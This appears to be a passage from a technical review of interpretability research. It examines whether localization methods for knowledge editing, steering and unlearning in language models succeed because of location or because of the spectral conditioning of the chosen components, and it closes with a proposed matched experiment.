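The design has some advantages as a control because facts edited at the same layer share the same weight matrix and key covariance, so differences between layers cannot hide a relationship with tracing. But the norm of the edits still varied from fact to fact. Hase and colleagues also tuned each method at layer 6 and used those settings at every layer, which may have exaggerated the differences between layers. They ran ROME before anyone had found the error in its code, although the other editors led to the same conclusion.

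Because each layer gets its own average, the gain from adding tracing cannot show whether the *average* tracing profile points to a good layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) come closer to answering this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited each fact at every layer using r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the "golden layer", the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. The table shows efficacy in percent for three of their five datasets, with the best layer per fact first and the golden layer second.

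| Model | ZsRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 | 99.7 / 98.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 99.0 / 97.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 100.0 / 97.6 | 93.0 / 85.4 | 99.9 / 97.9 |

In five of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference was not statistically significant, and in most of the others it was small. These gaps probably overstate the value of finding the right layer for each fact. If any edit had an independent 90 percent chance of working at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, a fixed layer would score 90 percent. Choosing the best layer for each fact after seeing the results would score almost 100 percent, even though every layer was equally likely to work for every fact.

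A golden layer chosen using a tenth of a dataset usually worked about as well on the remaining data as the layer chosen using that remaining data. Good layers also overlapped between datasets but were at different depths in different models. This suggests that the best layer to edit depends mostly on the model rather than on the fact being edited.

Averaged over facts, tracing is a usable but mediocre guide to which layer to edit. On WikiBio, editing the layer it picked gave an efficacy of only 69 percent on GPT-2 XL and 68 percent on Gemma. Datta and colleagues propose a rule that takes less compute. At each layer, they compute the inner product of the gradients for the old and new answers, then choose the layer where the sum over facts is largest. On GPT-2 XL, this improved the overall editing score by about 2 percent on average compared with tracing. Both methods beat randomly chosen layers.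 On ZsRE, the gradient rule raised the score over random layers from 0.63 to 0.71 on GPT-2 XL, from 0.83 to 0.86 on LLaMA2 and from 0.71 to 0.78 on Gemma.

The choice of layer therefore matters, but not as the storage account predicts. All these edits changed one layer with the same editor, but nobody matched their norms. The gradient rule isn't normalized either, so it can select a layer just because that layer's gradients are large.

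### Steering the heads with the best probes

Attention heads at first seemed to give much better evidence for localization. Wang and Veitch repeated a truthfulness experiment on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, using inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced the same year. This method steers the heads with the best probes at every token the model generates. The length of each head's steering vector is a common strength $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of the head's activations along the difference in means. The method therefore pushes every head equally relative to its natural variation, but the norms of the vectors differ.

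Wang and Veitch used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so the model cannot do well by giving empty answers. They steered the 16 heads whose probes performed best, then repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads, trying a range of strengths each time. Steering the selected heads worked far better ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

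A difference in means is only one way to intervene at a head, however, and may be a poor one. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one vector, and let $W_h$ be the part of the next matrix that reads head $h$. For a set $S$ of selected heads, the edit adds

$$(a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in S}W_h\,b_h$$

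to the layer's output. This is a rank-one LoRA update in which only the selected heads have a write vector $b_h$. Training adjusts $a$ and the $b_h$ to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a threshold.

Trained edits to the 16 probed heads worked about as well as an edit to all 1,024 heads, and much better than the original steering vectors had at those 16. But edits to random sets of heads often worked just as well, even for the sets that had done badly before, so this result is weak evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to all heads, though none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If that share is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would each work as well as editing all of them.

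Trained edits worked at random heads, which fits their suggestion that the original steering vectors were simply noisy at heads where probes did poorly. A trained edit doesn't depend on a difference in means, so it would avoid that noise, but they did not measure how noisy those vectors were.

The trained edits are also only partly local, because the write vectors $b_h$ are restricted to the selected heads but the read vector $a$ still covers every head in the layer. A single-head edit can therefore read information about truthfulness from the other 31 heads, possibly including one where a probe is highly accurate, and only has to write its correction through the chosen head. The results show that many heads can be used to write the correction, but not that the information needed to compute it is equally available at every head. Restricting $a$ to the same heads would test this.

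The two conditions used the same number of heads but may not have used the same number of layers. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 of the model's 32 layers on average, and each layer has its own trained pair of $a$ and $b$. If the probed heads were concentrated in fewer layers, the random sets had more read vectors. Wang and Veitch also did not match the norms of the trained edits.

Intervening on the probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than by what it writes. These heads may therefore have a special role in how the model ranks given answers, even though intervening on them is not needed to make it write truthful ones.

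### Unlearning when the location is known

A test of localization can fail because the location doesn't matter or because the method found the wrong one. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations. They worked with value vectors, the columns of the second feed-forward matrix. Each hidden unit adds its own value vector to the output.

They first tested three existing localization methods. After training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors, they used each method to rank the value vectors by their relevance to a tenth of the data. They then made the models unlearn that tenth by training only the top 10 percent of the vectors with the NPO loss. Stronger unlearning usually does more damage elsewhere, so they compared the methods at equal damage. They moved the weights from the original toward the unlearned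 model in small steps and measured forgetting at the point where general performance had fallen to 95 percent of its starting value. In the table, scores closer to zero mean better forgetting.

| Value vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | −20.4 | −21.1 |
| Random | −14.9 | −14.1 |
| Located by activation size | −16.8 | −14.4 |
| Located by MemFlex | −16.0 | −16.5 |
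| Located by WAGLE | −16.6 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did better than all three located sets in both models. One possible reason is that localization methods pick vectors that many texts share. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that these methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized sequences. Changing those neurons would also damage the model's knowledge of the authors it should remember.

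To rule out poor localization, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the facts. They trained a model on facts about the authors it should remember, then chose 10 percent of its value vectors at random and changed only those to teach it about the remaining authors. They then unlearned the remaining authors by training either the same vectors or a non-overlapping random set of the same size.

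Knowing the true location hardly helped unlearning. The true location gave better results in nine of 16 comparisons (two models, four unlearning losses and two measures), and no difference had a p-value below 0.3. With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, but there is no sign of a large one.

The usual losses may be too indirect to make use of the location, because they measure only the model's final output. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the vectors to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. The wrong vectors could match those outputs about as well as the right ones.

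Of the tests here, this one comes closest to varying only location. Both sets are random samples from the whole model, so they should be similar in depth, size and the inputs they receive, except for what training on the forgotten authors changed. The number of vectors, the loss and the damage were also equal, but the norm of the changes was not. The main limitation is the artificial setup, since ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 10 percent of the value vectors. Lee and colleagues also measured forgetting only immediately after unlearning.

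Location may matter more for whether forgetting lasts. Boglioni and colleagues similarly controlled where information was stored, but then tried to bring the forgotten information back. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model on ordinary text mixed with personal data about invented people. They divided these people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and let each group's data change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. With shares of 1 or 2 percent, the models did not memorize the data reliably.

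This makes it possible to measure the precision of an unlearning method. Precision is the probability that a random weight that stores forgotten data shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, trains all the weights, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex restrict their changes to certain parts of the model. The oracle uses gradient difference to change only the weights known to store the forgotten data. The table shows results for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model. Recall is the percentage of answer tokens the model still gets right.

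| Method | Precision | Recall, forgotten | Recall, kept | Probability of kept answers | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100 | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100 | 99.9% | −1.5 |

Every method except the oracle had a serious weakness. AlphaEdit removed too little of the targeted knowledge and damaged knowledge it should have preserved. SimNPO lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 29 points. With MemFlex, the answers meant to be preserved were still the model's top choice, but their probability fell to almost zero.

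The low precision scores are weaker evidence against the localization methods than they seem. The storage weights are scattered at random through every eligible matrix, so they make up about the same share of each one. A method that selects whole matrices, as MemFlex does, therefore cannot gain precision by choosing some over others, even if it would choose well for naturally stored knowledge. However, Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the selected components and found it was no higher.

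They then attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on other personal data the models had memorized and asking for each forgotten item 200 times. For email addresses, the oracle's models leaked data from the fewest people, while models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked data from many. For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The 7-billion-parameter model unlearned with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers despite a precision of 0.500, so high precision is not necessary to resist this attack.

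We also can't tell how much of the oracle's advantage comes from location. The oracle changed about 15 percent of the eligible weights, while SimNPO could change all of them. The oracle also used a different loss and, on the larger model, half the learning rate. Changing fewer weights might preserve general knowledge no matter which ones they are. The comparison lacks a control that applies the oracle's method to an equally large random set of other weights and then runs the same attack.

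The findings of Lee and colleagues suggest such a control might show that unlearning at the wrong location cancels the stored information instead of removing it, if other weights can imitate a model that never learned the facts. Cancellation and removal would look the same at first, but fine-tuning could undo the cancellation and expose the facts. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces (2025)* supports this idea with naturally stored knowledge. It identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and reports that existing unlearning methods barely alter them and mostly suppress their use. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

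### Located modules and small budgets

The best direct evidence for localization comes from interventions restricted to a few modules. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) introduced the unlearning method LOCUS and tested it on WMDP with Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct. For each hazardous question, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic, then swapped one component's activations between the two. A component scores high if the harmless activation makes the model worse at the hazardous question and the hazardous activation has the reverse effect on the harmless one. The search moves from layers to attention and feed-forward blocks and then to single matrices, keeping the top 20 percent at each stage.

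The effects were only partly concentrated. Within a single hazard domain, the top 20 percent of modules accounted for 40 to 49 percent of the total effect, depending on the model and domain.

To test whether these modules were better targets, Das and Roy applied the same intervention to $k$ located modules and to many random sets of $k$ modules. When $k$ was small or moderate, intervening on the located modules generally lowered WMDP accuracy substantially more. The advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and in several cases it nearly disappeared. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because a random half of all modules contains about half of any located set. Das and Roy describe a randomization test for the comparison but do not report its p-values.

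This control matched the number of modules but not their size. In Qwen3-8B, a feed-forward matrix has 12 times as many weights as the matrix that computes the keys for attention. If the search favors feed-forward matrices, the located sets contain more weights than random sets with the same number of modules. The norm of the change can also differ. The test reports only the loss of hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the located sets also did less damage per point of forgetting.

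In an ablation, Das and Roy removed one stage of LOCUS at a time, keeping the budget and settings the same. In all three models, replacing the located modules with an unspecific selection worsened the trade-off between forgetting and retained abilities more than any other change.

The headline comparison is harder to interpret, because some of LOCUS's advantage over gradient ascent may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and kept 95.8 percent of general performance. Plain gradient ascent on all weights reached 39.8 percent but kept only 87.4 percent. (The benchmark scores in the same paper imply that it kept about 79 percent, so one of these figures must be wrong.) LOCUS normally changes only 1 percent of the weights in the selected modules, and the number of weights changed matters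 by itself. When Das and Roy raised this share to 5 percent, WMDP accuracy fell by another 2.4 points, but retained performance dropped from 96.1 to 91.8 percent.

LOCUS also restricts the direction of its updates. Das and Roy collect gradients on harmless text and remove the part of each unlearning gradient that lies in the span of those gradients. To first order, the update then leaves the loss on that text unchanged, although then limiting the update to selected weights makes this slightly less exact. They also ran the same localized unlearning without this projection. At a WMDP accuracy of about 43 percent, the model kept 95.7 percent of its general performance with the projection and 94.8 percent without it. The gap widened with stronger forgetting.

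That benefit is small, about as large as the variation between runs in the main experiment. It is also only part of what direction contributes to LOCUS, because both versions started from a model in which an earlier step had already suppressed the hazardous directions, after removing their overlap with directions that ordinary text uses. The comparison isolates the second projection and doesn't measure how LOCUS would perform with no control over direction. The design is still useful because location and forgetting are the same in both versions.

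In recovery tests, models unlearned with LOCUS started from about the same WMDP accuracy as the others but regained their hazardous knowledge more slowly. With enough further training, they still recovered much of it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit, on facts about sports and on CounterFact, from confining edits and unlearning to components involved in looking up facts. These localized changes held up better across question formats than the baselines did, resisted relearning better, and had fewer side effects.

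Much of the evidence against localization thus concerns whether an intervention works right away, while much of the evidence for it concerns small edits or later recovery. These findings are compatible. Many locations may work for changing an answer when the edit is flexible, but fewer may work when the edit has to be small or withstand further training.

### What the comparisons held equal

The table lists the properties that each comparison matched and the main ones that it left free.

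| Study | Comparison | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Facts with larger and smaller tracing effects | Layer, weight matrix, method settings | Norm of the edit |
| Datta and colleagues | Best layer per fact and one fixed layer | Number of layers, editor | Norm of the edit |
| Wang and Veitch, mean differences | Probed and random heads | Number of heads, strength relative to natural variation | Norm and accuracy of the vectors |
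| Wang and Veitch, trained edits | Probed and random heads | Number of heads, training objective | Norm, number of layers |
| Lee and colleagues | True and random storage locations | Number of value vectors, loss, retained performance | Norm of the change |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Oracle and existing methods | Model, data to forget and keep | Number of weights, loss, learning rate, norm |
| Das and Roy, random sets | Located and random modules | Number of modules, type of intervention | Number of weights, norm, retained performance |
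| Das and Roy, projection | With and without projection | Modules, amount of forgetting | Norm of the change |

None of these studies matched the norm of the change. Xie and Alanwar did when they compared LoRA layers, but their two groups on Mistral had very different numbers of modules. Most of the studies instead matched the number of layers, heads or modules, which is a poor measure of an intervention's size. For example, the step in LOCUS that suppresses a hazardous input direction $q$ changes a matrix $W$ by an amount proportional to $\|Wq\|$. If one matrix stretches that direction by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 1, the step changes the first ten times as much, even though each counts as one module.

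## The argument that conditioning explains localization results

None of the comparisons between located components and other components matched the spectra of the two groups. Located components may therefore have done better because of conditioning rather than because they produce the behavior. This argument has four premises.

1. Layers, heads and modules differ in their spectral properties.
2. A change in these properties changes an intervention's outcome even when the component stays the same.
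3. Components with high localization scores tend to have favorable spectral properties.
4. Located components lose much of their advantage when the components they compete with have the same spectral properties.

Experiments directly support the claims that spectra differ and that the differences affect outcomes. The evidence linking these differences to localization scores is only indirect, and nobody seems to have tested whether matching spectra removes the advantage.

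### Spectra differ between components

Xie and Alanwar's intruder threshold is the strength at which a randomly placed rank-one update should produce a new leading direction. They calculated it for 868 matrices in four models. Across the matrices of each model, its standard deviation was between 44 and 91 percent of its mean. The threshold also varies among components at the same depth. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B contains 64 alternative feed-forward modules, called experts, and thresholds within one layer varied by a factor of 2.6.

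The layers above an intervention also have a spectrum. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure how much a small change $\delta$ to a layer's activation alters the model's next-word prediction. The alteration, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top HJ,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the final activation with respect to the layer's activation, and $H$ is the covariance of the words' output vectors under the current prediction. In GPT-2 Small, $G$ had condition numbers around ten million, and its effective rank was between 2 and 17 percent of the full dimension, depending on the layer. Compared with early layers, the condition number was three times smaller at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and forty times smaller at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B.

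Neighboring layers can be much more alike than distant ones. In their study of the covariance trap, Liu and colleagues found the same failure to generalize at every layer from 7 to 11, though it was somewhat worse in deeper layers. So spectra may help explain why layer 5 is better than layer 20, but not why it is better than layer 6.

### Spectra affect outcomes at a fixed component

Noise of equal norm did very different amounts of damage depending on which singular directions of a matrix it affected, and moving keys closer together in whitened space improved ROME's generalization without changing the layer. *FishBack* adds a similar experiment for steering. To change a verb form, such as "run" to "runs", it chooses the $\delta$ that minimizes $\delta^\top G\delta$ for a given change in the concept. If $q$ is the gradient of the concept score, the best direction is $G^{-1}q$, by the same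 algebra that gives ROME its read direction. When Wang and colleagues replaced $G$ with the identity and kept the layer and the change in the concept the same, the median side effect on unrelated words grew by a factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen.

The condition number is a poor guide to these gains. In the quadratic approximation, using the identity multiplies the total change in the prediction by

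$$\frac{(q^\top Gq)(q^\top G^{-1}q)}{\|q\|^4}.$$

With a condition number of ten million, this factor can be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. It is 1 if $q$ lies along an eigenvector of $G$, however ill-conditioned $G$ is. The method's ridge term lowers the maximum, but a median of 1.30 is still a tiny fraction of what the condition number allows. In the deepest layers tested on Llama and Qwen, the position of $q$ relative to the eigenvectors predicted the gain fairly well (rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62). In early layers it barely predicted the gain, which the theory does not explain so easily.

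Few experiments change only the spread of singular values. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) does this for hidden states in a study of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. After a layer had computed its attention, the researchers changed the singular values of its hidden states while preserving the mean, the singular directions and the total energy. This changed the sinks in later layers, and in GLM-Z1 the effect was larger than that of most random spectral changes of the same size ($p=0.03$). The experiment shows that the spectrum at a fixed layer has a causal effect on attention sinks, but it did not measure whether the spectrum affects an edit's success.

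*Meltdown* (2026) shows why such effects should not be inferred from correlations. It examines a model that generates 3D shapes from point clouds and sometimes fails abruptly. The entropy of an internal spectrum (the logarithm of one kind of effective rank) rises as the model approaches failure. This entropy accompanied the failures but did not decide whether an intervention worked, which depended on the direction of the change. A targeted repair rescued all 100 test runs while lowering the entropy only from 1.639 to 1.613. Keeping just the top 20 components lowered it further, to 1.582, and rescued none.

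The evidence therefore supports this premise strongly for the size and direction of an intervention, but only weakly for the spread of singular values itself.

### Localization scores and spectra

No published study appears to have measured causal tracing scores together with the spectrum of the key covariance $C$, or to have predicted edit success from both. Most of what such a study needs already exists. ROME and MEMIT require $C$ for every layer they edit, and Hase and colleagues recorded tracing effects and edit success for the same facts and layers. For each fact and layer, one could compute $k^\top C^{-1}k$, whose inverse is the smallest disturbance that a unit change at the key $k$ can cause. If tracing favors layers where edits cause little disturbance, this quantity should rise with the tracing effect. Because it varies between facts within a layer, the test would not depend on differences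 in depth.

Such a study would have to average tracing scores over several phrasings, because noise in the scores would hide a real correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording. Averages over many facts are steadier but do not always predict where to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the tracing profile correlated with editing success across layers at 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Two smooth curves over the same layers can easily correlate by chance, so two models are not enough to tell when tracing works.

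For probing, a link to the covariance follows from the mathematics. If two equally common classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and a mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the best linear probe has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\Delta\mu=(2,\,1)$ and variances of 100 and 1, this is 69.5 percent. Raising the first variance to 10,000 makes $\Sigma$ a hundred times worse conditioned but lowers the accuracy only to 69.1 percent. Raising the second variance to 4 instead *improves* the conditioning and lowers the accuracy to 60.6 percent. A probe's score therefore depends on the variance along the directions that distinguish the classes, and the condition number can move either way.

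In real models, too, probing scores need not follow the spectrum. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to recognize which of ten languages a word came from. Accuracy was at least 96 percent in every layer of every model. But in the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and most BLOOM models, probes using only the principal components that held 98 percent of the variance performed at chance, while probes using the remaining directions reached 99 percent or more. In OPT and XGLM, the principal components were enough in every layer. The information's position in the spectrum therefore varied greatly while the probing score stayed nearly constant, although a score this close to 100 percent could not have varied much.

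*Layer by Layer* (2025) derives theoretical connections between the entropy of a layer's representations, their effective rank and performance on downstream tasks. Downstream performance is close to what a probe measures, but these connections do not extend to interventions on a layer.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) relates the effect of steering at a layer to the layer's $d'$, the number of standard deviations between the means of two classes. Steering at the layer ranked highest by $d'$ achieved a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement, and trying the top three layers achieved 97 percent. This makes $d'$ useful for choosing a layer. But $d'$ depends on both the difference between the class means and the variance around them, so these results cannot show whether a layer steers well because it represents the concept strongly or because other variation there is small.

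### The closest existing study

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares steering effects with two measurements at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a layer's activations and checks whether the right word already scores highest. Sensitivity is the average change in the output scores caused by a small random perturbation, divided by the perturbation's size. If $J_{\text{out}}$ holds the derivatives of the output scores with respect to an activation of dimension $d$, the mean square of this ratio is $\|J_{\text{out}}\|_F^2/d$. Sensitivity therefore measures the total size of the later layers' singular values, not their spread.

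The table gives correlations with the steering effect across layers. The last column adjusts for layer number.

| Task | Logit lens | Sensitivity | Logit lens, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 0.87 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| Sequences | 0.81 | −0.83 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | −0.99 | 0.69 |
| Analogies | 0.87 | −0.92 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.76 | −0.73 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.78 | −0.71 | 0.51 |

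The two measurements also vary together. On arithmetic, sensitivity fell at every step from layer 18 to layer 24, from 1,038 to 415, while logit-lens accuracy rose from 0 to 64 percent. Depth alone could explain both trends. Billa did not adjust either measurement for the other, although the same 130 data points would allow it. Billa also added each steering vector at its natural length, which can differ between layers.

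An ordinary trained probe did not help in choosing a layer to steer in this experiment. It was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers had no effect. If the conditioning argument relies on probing scores to identify the favorable layers, this experiment provides no localization result for it to explain.

### Matching and the remaining advantage

In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the probed heads lost most of their advantage once every set of heads received a trained edit. Training equalized the quality of the edits but left the spectra unmatched. The result would support the conditioning argument only if poor spectra had caused the poor original vectors, and nobody measured whether they had.

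Other kinds of matching have removed little of the advantage that selected heads have over random ones. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads by their effect on a copying task and tested them on new examples. Removing the selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, so matching the layer reduced the advantage by only about 6 percent. The selected heads may still have had larger outputs or different spectra, and the paper does not rule out that part of their effect came from general disruption.

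Even if matching removed the advantage, the result could have an explanation other than conditioning. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that an intervention on one activation direction can work by combining a direction that normally has no effect on the output with one along which activations normally don't vary. It also shows that such interventions are roughly equivalent to rank-one weight edits. According to the paper, successful fact edits should exist in all the feed-forward layers between two model components that communicate the fact, whether or not those layers help recall it. Equal success at many layers would then follow from the model's architecture, without any difference in conditioning.

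### A layer may be right because it is well conditioned

One could accept every premise and still defend localization. If paraphrases of a fact have similar keys at a certain layer, that layer is a good place to edit. Training may have placed facts there because the keys are stable. Conditioning would then explain why edits work at the right location, and the two explanations would be compatible.

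This supports the choice of layer but not the claim that the layer stores the fact. If edits work well at that layer because its keys are stable, then stabilizing the keys at another layer should make edits there work nearly as well without moving any stored fact, which the storage claim would not predict.

The mediator reading fits fact editing. Within a single layer, tracing effects barely predicted which facts were easy to edit, so there is less correlation for a confounder to explain. The confounder reading is more plausible for attention heads, because a head's probing score and its steering vector come from the same activations.

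### Depth as a rival explanation

Depth could explain layer effects without reference to spectra. If an intervention is too early, the model may not have computed the relevant information yet, and if it is too late, few layers remain to act on the change. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered emotions in three multimodal models. The best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the model, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29 to 100 percent. The paper proposes that steering needs both readable information and enough remaining layers. For MiniCPM, the layer predicted by this rule was nine layers too early.

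Some of the effects of depth, however, come from measurable properties that vary between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature's geometry predicted how easily it could be steered, but that the prediction was weaker closer to the output. In a 2-billion-parameter model, steering at 92 percent of the depth mostly failed at the strengths tested. The paper attributes this to activations being much longer there, which makes a steering vector of fixed length relatively small. If so, scaling the vector to the length of the activations at each layer might remove much of the depth effect.

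This matching would not remove other effects of depth, such as the order in which a model processes the steps of a two-step question. The cleanest tests of conditioning therefore compare components within one layer.

### Noise is not ill-conditioning

A steering vector estimated from few examples is noisy, and more examples reduce the noise without changing the true covariance $\Sigma$. With $n$ examples per class, the expected squared error of a mean difference is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$. With 50 examples per class, this error is 4.04 both when the two variances are 100 and 1 (condition number 100) and when they are both 50.5 (condition number 1).

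The objection has merit because the most plausible confounder is noise in the vectors at heads with poor probes. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) similarly finds that strong steering is more common at layers where individual contrasts between examples point in a consistent direction. Like the directional agreement that Braun measured, this consistency does not measure conditioning.

Conditioning still affects which directions the noise takes and how much an inverse amplifies it. Researchers could test whether noise explains the advantage by re-estimating the vectors from ten times as many examples, which would shrink the sampling error by a factor of about 3.2. If the advantage shrank too, it would come from noise. Otherwise, it would need another explanation, such as an imbalance between topics in the data.

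### Harmless rescalings

Rescaling a gated module can change the condition number of $W$, the condition number of $C$ and the raw cosine between two keys without changing any output, so none of these can be the general cause of a model's fragility. Cain recommends either using quantities that do not depend on the coordinates or explaining why one chose particular coordinates.

The conditioning argument still holds in a narrower form. The transfer between two keys, the average disturbance $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top)$, the singular values of $WC^{1/2}$ and the accuracy of an unregularized probe can be causes, because they all stay the same under such rescalings. Wang and colleagues likewise scale their ridge term with the spectrum of $G$, so that rescaling the activations does not change the solution.

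A change of coordinates that leaves the model's behavior the same can also change the update an algorithm makes. Suppose the error at a token is $e$ and its key is $k$. A step of gradient descent on $W$ changes the output for that key by $-\eta\|k\|^2e$. If we multiply all keys by 10 and divide $W$ by 10, the model behaves the same, but a step with the same $\eta$ changes the output by 100 times as much. A quantity that depends on the coordinates can therefore affect the results of fine-tuning, LoRA and any method with a fixed ridge term, by changing the update.

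### The advantage at small budgets

In Das and Roy's unlearning experiments, located modules outperformed the same number of random ones at small budgets. This is the hardest result for the conditioning argument to explain. It would be expected if the hazardous knowledge depends on a few modules, since a random choice is unlikely to include them.

Conditioning could produce the same pattern if the search also selects modules that are easy to influence. To first order, swapping a module's activation changes the answer's score by the inner product of the activation difference and the gradient of that score. A module therefore has a high localization score when its activations differ a lot or later layers are very sensitive to them, even if it has no special role. The same sensitivity makes an unlearning step at that module more effective.

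The random modules also differed in depth, since they came from the whole model, whereas causal effects in Qwen3-8B were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. Das and Roy found that the directions for hazardous knowledge overlapped with those for ordinary abilities by 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing this overlap at located and random modules would show whether the search finds places where hazardous knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary abilities.

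None of this shows that conditioning actually causes the advantage. Located interventions also slowed relearning, and the conditioning argument doesn't include a developed explanation for that.

### A crossed experiment

The missing experiment would compare located components with random ones, once with matched spectra and once without. Attention heads are a good choice because a 7-billion-parameter model has about a thousand of them, all the same size, with many in each layer. For each head, let $W$ be the part of the output matrix that reads from it and $C$ the uncentered covariance of its outputs. The intervention is a rank-one edit to $W$, so its read and write directions both belong to the chosen head, whereas Wang and Veitch's trained edits could read from every head in the layer.

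**What to match.** Write the edit as $\Delta W=MC^{-1/2}$ and train $M$. Then

$$\|M\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right),$$

so a fixed norm of $M$ gives every head the same average squared disturbance. The effective rank of a rank-one edit is always 1, so the effective rank to match is that of the head's ordinary output, $WC^{1/2}$. The intruder threshold should also come from the singular values of $WC^{1/2}$, because the threshold of $W$ alone depends on the scaling. Since $M$ has only one singular value, two heads with equal thresholds and equal disturbance also have the same strength relative to the threshold. The edits should stay well below it, because Xie and Alanwar found that real updates typically produced intruders at 0.85 times the predicted strength, and at 0.61 times on Mistral.

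The experiment would pair each located head with a random head that has similar values, from the same layer if possible. It should not match the pairs on how strongly later layers use the head for the behavior in question, because that is what localization is meant to detect. In the unmatched condition, the random heads would come from anywhere in the model, and the edits would have equal norm in the original coordinates.

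A poorly trained edit makes a good location look bad, so researchers should train every head's edit with the same objective, number of starting points and range of learning rates, then choose each head's best edit on validation data. Training $M$ with plain gradient descent also keeps the scale of a head's outputs from affecting how fast it learns. Researchers should repeat the training at several edit strengths $\|M\|_F$ and compare whole curves, since a single strength may suit one head better. They should compute localization scores on separate data, using several phrasings.

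The experiment is informative only where edits at located heads work better than edits at random heads before the heads are matched. For truthfulness, trained edits worked about as well at random heads as at located ones, so the comparison should use small disturbances and also measure whether the change persists after further fine-tuning. The table shows how well each account predicts the edits will work when the random heads are matched to located heads with typical spectra.

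| Account | Located, unmatched | Random, unmatched | Located, matched | Random, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only location matters | High | Low | High | Low |
| Spectra explain the whole advantage | High | Low | High | High |
| Both contribute | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Edits work almost anywhere | High | High | High | High |

Some pairs should have unfavorable spectra. If spectra explain the whole advantage, the located heads in these pairs should do as badly as their random partners. If only location matters, they should still do well.

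The comparison needs enough pairs for a null result to be informative. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting an average advantage of 5 points with 80 percent power takes about 32 pairs. There may be no random heads similar enough to the located ones to form pairs. That would make the comparison impossible, but it would also be the first direct evidence that localization scores and spectra are correlated.

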